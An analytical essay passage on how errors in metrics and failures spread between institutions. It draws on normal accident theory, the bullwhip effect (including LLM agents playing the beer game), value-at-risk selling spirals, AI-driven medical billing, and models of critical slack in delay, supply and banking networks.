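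Leveson and colleagues prefer to judge each design separately. They think both camps have confused existing systems with the systems that engineers could build. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a system, often for efficiency, and they can choose differently. Perrow was right about the limits of redundancy, but redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Removing a hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material, is usually cheaper and more effective. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting everything that might sink it.

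*Machine Failing* makes a related criticism about military software. Both theories start with a system already in use, but by then contractors and procurement officials have made most of the choices that affect safety. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. In the usual "waterfall" process, developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

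In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not think anyone would run the computer for that long. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to the distance between the soldiers and the programmers. It concludes that this was not a normal accident, since the cause was well understood, and that better habits in the Army could not have prevented it.

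The study's four main cases include the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Machine Failing* attributes that accident mainly to choices about software development, whereas Dulac and colleagues cite it as evidence of how combat affects a reliable crew. Both could be right, and four cases are too few to show how often software development is to blame. One of the four is a success, the military's use of more iteratively developed software in the 2021 Kabul airlift. The argument does fit proxy metrics closely, because someone, probably not a nurse, had to decide that the hospital's software would count a bed as free based on a prediction.

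### Tests in oil refineries

Case studies can't show whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others, because researchers usually pick the cases after something has gone wrong. A better test is to score a whole group of plants, including those that had no accidents. Frederick Wolf attempted this for the oil industry, at first with Berniker. Perrow praised their 1999 paper for measuring complexity and coupling effectively, and said it supported and even extended his theory. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf remarked that very few other tests had appeared since 1984.

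Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes how Wolf scored the complexity of refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as processing units, links and nodes. The links are pipes that carry raw material, products and waste. The nodes are the points where pipes and units connect, and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. The number of possible states grows much faster than the plant does. If every control point had only two settings, ten of them would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty would allow more than a million. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

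A later paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), concentrated on coupling. It examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred (p = .01). Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the requirements of the process.

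These studies are the most direct support for Perrow's theory, but "validated" is too strong. Sammarco notes that the complexity index works only for refineries and that Wolf tested the theory on a narrow range of accidents. A more basic problem is that a plant with more pipes has more places to leak, so complex refineries could have more releases even if every release were a simple component failure. A count of releases and fires cannot be used to tell how many came from the unforeseen combinations that the theory is about. The result on resources is similarly uncertain, because a refinery that is short of money may cut back on maintenance as well as slack.

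Even so, if spending helps determine how tightly a system is coupled, managers in a network of institutions can buy back some slack. Pessimists would reply that competition gives managers little reason to do so.

Sammarco tried to measure complexity in software. In an experiment, 32 people used both a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, half starting with each, and answered questions about it. The complexity scores came from diagrams of how the program's variables depend on one another. One score is the number of independent paths through a diagram. A chain in which each variable affects only the next scores 1, while four heavily interlinked variables can score 5. Five of the 15 scores tracked people's answers, and people found the system less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use as complexity rose. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses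 operators, but it does not show that the confusion causes accidents. None of the scores measured delay or slack.

Wolf and Sammarco have at least partly answered Hopkins's complaint about vague terms, but only for particular types of system. A similar index for hospitals and insurers would have to score how each institution reads and acts on the others' figures, which is much harder to observe than a physical connection such as a pipe.

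### What automation might add

If most accidents come from known hazards and poor design, institutions can reduce the risks of AI before they depend on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that established safety methods can be applied to AI despite its novelty. It recommends designing hazards out where possible and giving senior staff specific responsibility for safety, since a model's good test scores do not make the whole system safe. *Machine Failing* also treats past military software as a sound guide to the risks of military AI.

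Optimists can add that automation may bring protections of its own, such as software that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. The evidence from carriers and refineries doesn't test this. But the software's speed can cancel the gain. A program that is wrong a tenth as often as a clerk but decides a hundred times as fast makes ten times as many errors in an hour.

Automation may also find substitutes faster. Perrow's web depends on people finding another route when the usual one fails, and a program can search more routes in less time. If one hospital fills up, dispatch software could check every other hospital in the region within seconds, though this helps only if one of them has a free bed and an accurate count of its free beds.

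Finally, a program can run checks continuously. It could compare a hospital's predicted departures with its actual departures every hour and warn staff when the two began to differ. But more warnings are not always better, as the operators at Three Mile Island found. The program would also need evidence from outside the metric it was checking, such as the survey of patients that cast doubt on English hospitals' four-hour figures.

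## Do errors in metrics spread as broken parts do?

Perrow developed his theory on systems of valves, pumps and pipes, where the water stops when a pump stops, whether or not anybody is watching. A proxy error spreads only through the decisions people or programs base on it. A hospital could overstate its free beds for a year and harm nobody, as long as nobody relied on the count. The dispute is therefore over whether decisions transmit failures between institutions as reliably as pipes do between machines.

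Errors in metrics can spread as broken parts do, by two routes. One institution may use another's metric in its own calculations, as the dispatch software does with the bed count. Or an institution may have to act on a reading in a way that changes conditions for everyone else. Something like this happened inside Three Mile Island, where the operators' training required them to cut the cooling when the tank level rose.

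### Orders in place of demand

The best-studied case of a metric passed on as an input comes from supply chains. A manufacturer that can't see what shoppers buy has to use the orders it receives as a proxy metric for demand. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shoppers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and the orders reaching the company did so even more. They named this the bullwhip effect.

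Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate its size for a retailer with a simple routine. Each week the retailer forecasts demand by averaging the last p weeks of sales, then orders enough to cover the forecast for L weeks, where L is the lead time between order and delivery. Apart from adjustments to safety stock, the order works out as

order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that has just dropped out of the average.

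Suppose a retailer has a two-week lead time and forecasts sales from a five-week average. If customers normally buy 100 cases a week but buy 110 one week, the retailer orders 114. It needs 110 to replace what it sold and four more because its forecast has risen by two cases a week over the two-week lead time. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders only 96. If the wholesaler treats the 114 as customer demand and follows the same routine, it orders about 120, and the next firm up orders about 127, even though shoppers bought only ten extra cases and no firm made a mistake.

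When sales vary randomly and independently from week to week, the variances of the two terms in the order add up. This gives a lower bound on how much one stage amplifies the variance:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The formula gives a lower bound because a retailer's orders are even more erratic if it also keeps adjusting its safety stock. Michna's *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (2014) credits the formula to *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, and derives it as an equality by a slightly different method.

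With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12 for one stage. If three firms in a row each forecast from the orders they receive, the bounds multiply to about 9.5, so orders swing roughly three times as widely as customer demand. If all three can see customer demand, their lead times add up instead, and the bound for L = 6 is about 6.3. Sharing this information therefore removes about a third of the variance. Much of the amplification comes from reacting to every change in the figures when deliveries take weeks, which can happen even when the metric is accurate.

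The amplification in the formula depends only on the ratio of L to p, which also complicates the pessimists' premise that automation is dangerous because it removes delay. Software that speeds up deliveries lowers L and reduces the amplification, but software that uses only the latest figures lowers p and increases it. With p = 1, a single stage multiplies the variance by at least 13, whereas averaging over 20 weeks would lower that minimum to 1.22.

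Retailers can also distort their orders on purpose. When they expect a shortage and think the supplier will ration goods by order size, they order more than they want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the order has become a way to claim a share of the supply.

### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions.

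On average, the better agents beat the students. With no special preparation, agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77 per cent lower than the students', and with some help as much as 80 per cent lower. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs roughly double the students'. These results support the optimists' claim that better software starts fewer cascades.

But some runs went badly when Long and colleagues played the game 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions. The Qwen agents' costs averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847 in the worst run, while agents on GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. The Qwen retailer's orders differed little from run to run, but the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought four units every week, so the agents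 had created the disturbance themselves.

A common way to steady a language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Polls of 10 and even 100 answers did not help here, because the model kept overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer that was already on its way. Repeated answers from one model provide some redundancy but not an independent check.

A fixed budget, which stopped agents from placing panic orders, worked better. It lowered costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini but by only 3 per cent for Qwen. Telling every agent the current customer demand also helped, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it made the more advanced models do worse than with the current figure alone.

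The most effective remedy was more training. After researchers trained a shared Qwen model on simulated games using the costs at all four firms, its average cost fell to 952 and its worst to 1,353. Training each firm's agent only on its own costs did not restore coordination across the chain. The second result matters for separate institutions because a hospital has no access to an insurer's costs and little reason to reduce them.

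*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) points to another difficulty for networks whose members use different software. It treats the bullwhip effect as a product of friction between players who only react to the numbers and players who think about the rest of the supply chain.

The test used small models, so the instability may shrink with the much stronger ones that now exist. The game, with four firms and one product, also leaves out the people who might call a supplier about a strange order. It still shows that agents that perform well on average can pass on and enlarge one another's errors.

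### A limit that forces sales

Banks illustrate the other route, in which a reading forces an institution to act. Value at risk is the estimated loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a bell curve, it equals 2.33 × daily volatility × the size of the position, where volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement. Banks estimate volatility largely from recent prices, so the estimate is a proxy metric for the risk ahead.

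Suppose a bank sets a limit of $10 million. At a daily volatility of 1 per cent, it may hold up to 10 ÷ (2.33 × 0.01), or about $429 million, of an asset. If volatility rises to 1.5 per cent, the permitted position drops to about $286 million and the bank has to sell about $143 million. Other banks with similar limits sell too. Their sales move prices, which raises volatility and lowers the permitted position again.

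Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly sales affect volatility. A 1 per cent rise in volatility forces the banks to sell about 1 per cent of what they hold. If selling that much raises volatility by only half a per cent, each round is smaller than the last. In the example, volatility would settle at 2.25 per cent and the bank would keep about $191 million, less than half its original position. If selling 1 per cent of the holdings raises volatility by more than 1 per cent, each round is larger than the last, and the selling continues until somebody suspends the limit or a buyer without such a limit steps in.

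A few faulty prices in the data could raise the estimate of volatility, and the forced sales would then make the wrong estimate come true. The economist Jon Danielsson has proposed a corollary of Goodhart's law for such cases, that a risk model breaks down once regulators use it as a rule. The model describes how prices moved when traders were selling for different reasons, but a common rule gives them all the same reason to sell at the same time.

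Unlike the firms in a supply chain, the banks here may all have accurate and up-to-date figures. Checking the metric would not help them, because the rule obliges them to sell even when the metric is correct. The numbers above are only an illustration, and the effect in a real market depends on how much of the market such banks own. Automated trading can also compress selling into minutes, as in the flash crash of 2010.

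### The reinsurer's missing inspections

Perrow's example of a reinsurance company shows how an institution can stop producing good information that others depend on. The company cut its property inspectors while it profited from currency trades, and those who remained no longer had time to rate risks properly. *Accidents, Normal* notes that insurers had traditionally promoted safe practices because they did not want to pay claims. This company now wanted premiums to trade with, which it could also collect from risky plants.

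The company lost more on fires and explosions, which should have prompted it to bring the inspectors back. But its currency profits more than covered the losses, so it had no financial reason to change course. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk", because the public bore the consequences of the accidents. A plant manager might also have taken ordinary insurance cover to mean that the plant was an ordinary risk, in which case the error would have spread as an input too. Perrow doesn't describe anyone making that mistake, and he gives no figures for the extra fires. The case is anecdotal evidence, though the mechanism is plausible.

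### Hospitals and insurers

American medical billing is a current example of AI on both sides of a metric. Insurers pay hospitals for most inpatient stays according to the patient's diagnosis, and they pay more if the hospital records complications. The diagnosis codes are therefore a proxy metric for how sick patients are and how much care they need. Hospitals increasingly use software that turns conversations with patients into notes and searches them for diagnoses to bill. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of large insurers in 16 states were using AI for some purpose in a 2024 survey.

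In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), working for the insurers, examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They found that one tenth of hospitals raised the share of admissions they coded as complex from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent, while at the other hospitals it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent. The clearest case was anemia caused by blood loss in childbirth, which rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent of maternity admissions at the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent at those hospitals. An insurer audited maternity cases at one hospital system with an extreme increase and found that fewer than 20 per cent met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

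The audit is good evidence of proxy error at that hospital system, but the insurer picked an outlier. The role of AI is less certain. Wennberg and colleagues infer it mainly from timing, since hospitals were adopting the software in the same years. They do not compare hospitals that had the software with hospitals that did not. The hospitals with the fastest growth also started well below the others, so some of the increase may be diagnoses they had previously missed.

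Estimates of the cost of aggressive coding with AI vary widely. In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* linked about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to such coding. LaPointe's (2026) *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* reports that in September the association put the cost at about $942 million over two years. The software's vendors reply that it corrects years of incomplete records.

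Hospitals dispute the insurers' account too. The American Hospital Association (AHA) argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients really are sicker, partly because simpler cases have moved out of hospital wards. A standard index of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, but it can't settle the question because it may depend on what hospitals record. The AHA also accuses insurers of automatically paying for a cheaper code without reading the medical record. It points out that insurers exaggerate illness when they are the ones paid for it, citing a 2025 estimate by a congressional advisory body that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

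The errors affect institutions that did not make them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop in January 2026 for hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that some insurers have responded to the rise in coding with across-the-board payment cuts. These may fall hardest on providers that never bought the software, and those providers are more often small, rural or independent. If so, this is a cascading metric failure, because inflated codes at one hospital reduce the income of another. The cuts would also give those providers a reason to buy the software.

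The costs can also reach employers and patients, as insurers raise premiums when they expect higher bills. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly 70 per cent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends inflating commercial costs in the coming year. Mehmet Oz, the head of the federal Medicare agency, also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but he thinks the eventual savings will be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

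Participants in the PHTI workshop also described "bot wars" over prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. Providers' software submits and appeals requests, insurers' software answers them, and the number of messages grows. Each round costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. PHTI found that AI may make the process cheaper for individual organizations but had not lowered the total cost.

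So far, though, people have been able to slow the exchange, which makes it look more like Perrow's web than a chemical plant. Several insurers paused or withdrew their payment cuts after providers objected and state regulators looked into them, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict the practice.

### What lets an error spread

An error passes most easily to an institution that has no independent way of checking it. A factory without sales data has to rely on the orders it receives. An insurer can check a claim against the medical record, but doing this for every claim would be expensive. A check also has to be used regularly. In private Medicare plans, only 12 per cent of prior authorization refusals are appealed, although 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the least justified refusals, so the share of all refusals that are wrong is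 probably below 82 per cent, but the figures suggest that many wrong refusals stand because nobody challenges them.

Errors also spread more easily when they lean in one direction. If half of all hospitals exaggerated their patients' illnesses and half understated them by the same amount, the insurers' total bill would hardly change and premiums could stay the same. But hospitals earn more when they record a more serious code, so their errors are more likely to exaggerate illness. The reinsurer's inspectors likewise had a reason to accept bad risks and little reason to turn away good ones.

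Finally, an error can keep growing if the response to it feeds back into the metric. Forced sales raise the volatility that triggered them. In medical billing, a hospital that loses income when an insurer cuts its payments may code more aggressively to make up the difference. Feedback can also offset an error. If insurers lowered the price of each inflated code in proportion, total spending would return to roughly its old level, although hospitals that had coded accurately would be worse off. Participants in the PHTI workshop generally supported adjusting prices.

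An error can spread without meeting all of these conditions. In the bullwhip effect, errors are too high as often as too low and the orders don't change what customers buy, yet the swings in orders still grow at every stage. In the value-at-risk spiral, an independent figure doesn't stop the spread unless the bank is free to ignore its limit. So the pessimists' premise that errors can pass between institutions is sound, but how far an error spreads depends on the details of each link.

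### How metrics differ from broken parts

A pump usually fails at a definite moment, but coding at the fastest-growing hospitals rose over three years, and no single claim marked the point where it went wrong. A slow error leaves more time to respond than the operators had at Three Mile Island, which favors the optimists, but people use that time only if they know something is wrong.

The operators at the nuclear plant had more alarms than they could use, but no alarm goes off when a hospital records too much anemia, because each claim looks normal by itself and the hospital's income is rising. Wennberg and colleagues published their analysis almost four years after the earliest claims it covered. The reinsurer's accounts also looked healthy while its metric was failing. Early detection needs a second measure that would move differently if the first were wrong, as the transfusion rate did.

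Errors in metrics can also cancel out, whereas one broken pump can't make up for another. Suppose a regional planner adds up the free beds at 25 hospitals, and each count is typically wrong by two beds, at random and in either direction. The total will typically be wrong by about 2 × √25 = 10 beds, not 50. This protects decisions about the whole region, but it doesn't help a patient in an ambulance heading to a hospital whose count is wrong. The errors also won't cancel out if the hospitals share software that makes all their counts wrong in the same direction.

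Cancellation also doesn't stop amplification further along. Chen and colleagues extended their model to many retailers ordering from one manufacturer. Random differences between the retailers' customers partly cancel, so total demand is steadier in proportion to its size. But they found the same lower bound on amplification as for a single retailer, so in the example above, the variance of total orders is still at least 2.12 times the variance of total demand.

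The incentive to repair is also different. The owner of a plant wants a broken pump fixed, because the plant can't run properly without it. A hospital that earns more from a wrong code has less reason to look for the error, and so does an insurer that saves money on a wrong refusal. Whoever is losing money then has to find the error, and that may be a patient who never sees the code.

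## How much slack a network needs before errors stop spreading

An error that reaches a second institution goes no further if that institution has enough slack to absorb it. Physicists and economists have studied how much slack is enough in models of late trains, firms short of supplies and banks that can't collect their debts. In most of these models, disturbances fade after a few steps if slack is above a threshold and reach most of the network if it is below, so a small cut in slack can be enough to let them spread.

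### How many failures each failure causes

The simplest model needs only one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average cascade therefore contains

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures. That is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Once R reaches 1 the sum has no limit. Epidemiologists use the same number to judge whether an infection will spread.

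R depends on both the number of links and the amount of slack. If six institutions read a hospital's bed count, and each has a 15 per cent chance of being so stretched that a wrong count causes an error of its own, then R = 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. A seventh reader would raise R to 1.05, and so would a loss of slack that raised each institution's chance to 17.5 per cent.

Extra slack helps more when the network is close to the threshold. Lowering R by 0.09 shrinks the average cascade from 100 failures to 10 if R was 0.99, but only from 2 to 1.7 if R was 0.5. A manager in a network far below the threshold may therefore see almost no benefit from spare staff who would prevent many failures in a network near it.

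Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If every failure causes either two more or none, then at R = 0.9 the first failure causes two more in 45 per cent of cascades. The other 55 per cent end there, although the average size is ten. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, shows that when R is just below 1, the probability of a cascade of size S generally falls in proportion to S^(−3/2), so a cascade of 100 failures is about 32 times rarer than a cascade of 10. Cascades become much rarer than this beyond a size of roughly 1/(1 − R)², which is 100 failures at R = 0.9 and 10,000 at R = 0.99.

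Even above the threshold, many cascades die out by chance. In the two-or-none example with R = 1.1, about 82 per cent of them do, so a network could survive several failures before one kept spreading. A larger number of isolated failures is better evidence of safety. If R had been 1.1 at the time of the year 2000 computer problem, the chance of 20 independent failures all dying out would have been under 2 per cent. The many isolated failures that Perrow described therefore suggest that R was below 1 then, though they can't show what it is now.

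### The critical buffer

R doesn't say how much slack a network needs. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, calculate this for delays. Their network consists of nodes, which could be trains, firms or hospital wards. At every step, each node waits for K others and has a buffer of B hours. Its delay is

delay = max(0, worst delay among its K inputs − B) + a new local disturbance.

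For example, an operation that needs a surgeon, a bed and a blood result has K = 3. If they are one, two and five hours late and the schedule has three spare hours, they delay the operation by two hours. A half-hour problem in the operating room raises the delay to two and a half hours. With six spare hours, the operation would start only half an hour late.

The critical buffer is the buffer size below which disturbances accumulate across the network instead of dying out. Moran and colleagues find a formula for it when disturbances are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, so that small disturbances are common and large ones increasingly rare. They also assume that every node has the same buffer and waits for a new random set of K nodes at each step.

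The formula comes from asking whether delays can settle into a steady pattern. In such a pattern, the share of nodes that are more than τ hours late shrinks as e^(−ατ) when τ is large, where α is a constant. One step of the model changes that share in three ways. Waiting for the worst of K inputs multiplies it by about K, because any of them could be the very late one. Subtracting the buffer multiplies it by e^(−αB), and adding a new disturbance multiplies it by 1/(1 − α). The pattern is steady only if these effects cancel:

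K × e^(−αB) / (1 − α) = 1.

When the buffer is large, some value of α between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation. As the buffer shrinks, a point comes where no value does. That point is the critical buffer, and it satisfies

B × e^(1 − B) = 1/K.

For K = 2 the critical buffer is 2.68, because 2.68 × e^(−1.68) is about 0.5. The equation's other solution, which is below 1, doesn't matter here. Since the model has no natural unit of time, halving every disturbance halves the critical buffer.

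| Inputs each node waits for (K) | Critical buffer, average disturbance of 1 hour | Critical buffer, average disturbance of half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 7.64 | 3.82 |

A node with one input needs a buffer only as long as the average disturbance. A second input raises the requirement to 2.68 times the average, because the later of two inputs tends to be later than average, and that input was in turn delayed by the later of two others. Each further input adds less than the one before. A node with a hundred inputs needs less than three times the buffer of a node with two, so a network can become much denser without needing proportionally more slack.

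If the buffer is too small, the average delay grows by the shortfall at every step. With five inputs and a buffer of three hours, each step adds about one hour, so a typical node is about 100 hours late after 100 steps. With no buffer, each step adds 3.99 hours. An operator could in principle find the critical buffer by removing all the slack and measuring how fast delays grow, but this experiment would be unacceptable in a hospital.

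A buffer slightly above the critical size prevents delays from growing endlessly but still allows very long disruptions. In one simulation of 10,000 nodes with seven inputs each and a buffer less than 0.2 per cent above the critical size, the average delay at one point rose above the buffer and stayed there for 24,582 steps. In the simulations with five inputs per node, reducing the margin above the critical size to a tenth of its previous value made such episodes about seven times as long on average, and the total excess delay in each about 50 times as large.

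The formula is exact only for an infinitely large network. In simulations with 10,000 nodes and five inputs, the critical buffer was 3.67 instead of 3.99, so real networks may need somewhat less slack than the table suggests. The results were similar when extreme disturbances were rarer, but Moran and colleagues expect the transition to be different if extreme disturbances are common.

### Tests on real networks

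Detailed data on firms' orders and stocks are rarely available, so Moran and colleagues ran the model on records of who met whom, at 20-second intervals, in a high school and a workplace, with simulated delays passing between people who met. The threshold buffer in both networks was smaller than an idealized network of similar size would need, probably because the contacts were sparse. Just below the threshold, the rate at which delays grew was proportional to the buffer's shortfall raised to the power 5/2, so halving the shortfall made delays grow almost six times more slowly. In a network like this, operators who had cut slack slightly too far might not notice for a long time.

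In *Phase changes in delay propagation networks*, Belkoura and Zanin (2016) used real delays from the 100 busiest airports in Europe between March and August 2011. For each pair of airports, they tested whether delays at one led to delays at the other. They found such a link in 18 per cent of possible cases for delays in general, and in 65 per cent for unusually long delays.

Comparing these figures gives only weak evidence that the network absorbs small delays and spreads large ones, because Belkoura and Zanin used a different statistical test for each figure. In the test for long delays, they also picked the definition of "long" that gave the strongest result for each pair of airports, which makes links easier to find.

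Large airports passed on less delay, and Belkoura and Zanin suggest that standby aircraft and extra runways may be the reason. But traffic explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how many other airports an airport's long delays affected. An airport's role in normal conditions was also a poor predictor of its role in a disruption. Malta's airport spread delays to more airports than any other in normal conditions but lost most of its importance in disrupted ones. An operator who places buffers where everyday problems start may therefore leave the network open to rarer, larger ones that start elsewhere.

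### Fewer disturbances, more dependencies

Optimists expect software to make fewer mistakes than people, and pessimists expect it to add links between institutions. The critical buffer formula can be used to compare these effects. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real network of institutions.

In a hypothetical group of hospitals and clinics, each stage of a patient's care waits for two others, and the average disturbance is one hour. The critical buffer is 2.68 hours, and the schedule allows 3. New software then halves the average disturbance, which lowers the critical buffer to 1.34 hours, and managers cut the schedule's buffer to 1.5 hours. Delays still die out. But if the software also makes each stage wait for ten others, the critical buffer rises to 2.44 hours, and delays grow by about 57 minutes at every step despite the smaller disturbances.

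The original three-hour allowance would have been enough even with ten inputs. In this example, automation causes a collapse only because managers also cut the slack. Whether competition would push them to do so is a separate question. Even if managers leave the slack unchanged, adding enough dependencies can cancel the benefit of better software. With 15 inputs, the critical buffer is slightly above the 2.68 hours the group needed before it had the software.

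K counts only the inputs that a node can't do without. A scheduling program that consults ten data sources but can carry on when one is missing has a K below ten. Designers can therefore keep the critical buffer small by letting programs proceed on partial information, although those programs may then make other mistakes.

### Stocks and substitute suppliers

Stock in a warehouse works much like spare hours in a schedule, because it lets a firm keep working while it waits for a late delivery. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which each firm makes one product from K inputs. The inputs have no substitutes and spoil over time, and the scarcest one limits production. Each firm's productivity varies randomly, independently of the others. The number κ measures the precautionary stock. At κ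 = 0 a firm buys only what it needs for the next step, and at κ = 2 it has enough for three steps without deliveries.

The economy survives if firms' inventories are large enough relative to the random shocks, and output then fluctuates around a steady level. If inventories are too small, one firm's shortage leaves its customers short, then their customers, until production everywhere falls to almost nothing. An economy with inventories this small can still recover from a small disturbance that affects all firms equally, so testing it with such a disturbance would not reveal the danger.

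Volatility is a better warning, and Martin and colleagues measured it as the ratio of swings in total output to swings in the firms' own productivity. In simulations of 750 firms with six inputs each, this ratio rose steeply as the economy approached the boundary from the safe side. It grew roughly with the inverse square root of the remaining distance, so it about doubled each time that distance fell by three quarters. It rose even faster when goods spoiled almost immediately. But an observer would need to measure the firms' own shocks separately, or larger shocks would look the same as thinner buffers.

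Just past the boundary, collapse is almost certain but slow. For goods that spoil quickly, the expected time to collapse is roughly the critical shock size divided by the amount by which shocks exceed it. If shocks are 10 per cent above the critical size, collapse takes about 10 steps, and if they are 1 per cent above it, about 100. The economy can look healthy for most of that time.

Larger stocks do not always help. If the shocks are big enough, no amount of stock prevents a collapse. When goods are perishable, firms with large stocks also have to keep replacing what spoils, and those orders take up other firms' capacity. Beyond a certain stock level, the economy can't produce enough to fill the stocks, or it starts to swing between shortage and surplus. With the settings in Martin and colleagues' main simulations, the economy was safe from small general disturbances only when κ was between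 about 1.1 and 5.

Firms can also protect themselves with redundancy. If a firm has M possible suppliers for each input and always buys from the one with the highest output, it runs short only when all of them have bad luck at once. In the model, a supplier's productivity is equally likely to rise or fall from one step to the next, so all M get worse together with probability 1/2^M. Among K inputs, the expected number with no improving supplier is K/2^M. This falls below one when

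M > log K / log 2,

and beyond that number of suppliers the fragile region disappears. A firm with ten inputs needs more than 3.3 suppliers for each, which in practice means its usual supplier and three alternatives. Fewer suppliers still help. When firms have very many inputs, a second supplier for each raises the largest shock the economy can withstand by about 40 per cent.

The result gives a mathematical form to Perrow's idea of a web, in which people find another route when the usual one fails. It also supports the optimists' hope that software will find substitutes faster. But firms have to switch before the shortage has spread, a point Martin and colleagues argue from their equations and did not simulate. The suppliers' problems also have to be independent, and they may not be if all the suppliers rely on the same software.

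Martin and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the model that slack and redundancy matter. In a study of French firms during the COVID-19 supply disruptions, firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost much more output than others. The study doesn't show that the French economy was near a threshold. The model leaves out prices, so a shortage never gives anyone a reason to produce more or use less.

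### When links share the loss

In the delay model, every extra link is one more thing that can go wrong, but in lending an extra link can also divide a loss among more institutions. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 identical banks with random links. Each bank had lent 20 per cent of its assets to other banks in equal shares, and its capital could absorb a loss of up to 4 per cent of its assets before it failed. When a bank failed, its lenders lost everything they had lent to it. If one borrower failed, a bank that had lent to four others would lose 5 per cent of its assets and fail too, while a bank that had lent to eight would lose 2.5 per cent and survive.

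More links therefore raise R by giving a failing bank more lenders to hurt, but also lower it by making each lender less likely to fail. Gai and Kapadia made one random bank fail and counted the result as contagion if more than 5 per cent of the banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 80 per cent when each bank had lent to three or four others on average. When the average was above eight, contagion occurred in at most 5 of every 1,000 runs, but every bank failed whenever it occurred.

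The bank with eight borrowers shows why. It can survive the failure of one borrower but not two, which would cost it 5 per cent of its assets. Few cascades spread far enough to hit such a bank twice, but when one does, the links that used to spread losses thinly bring it losses from several borrowers. Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile". They warn that a system's survival of large shocks in the past is little evidence that it will survive the next one, because a shock of the same size may hit a weaker point.

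Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove a similar result for banks with large debts to one another. Their threshold is the total money the banks have left after paying depositors and other creditors who must be paid first.

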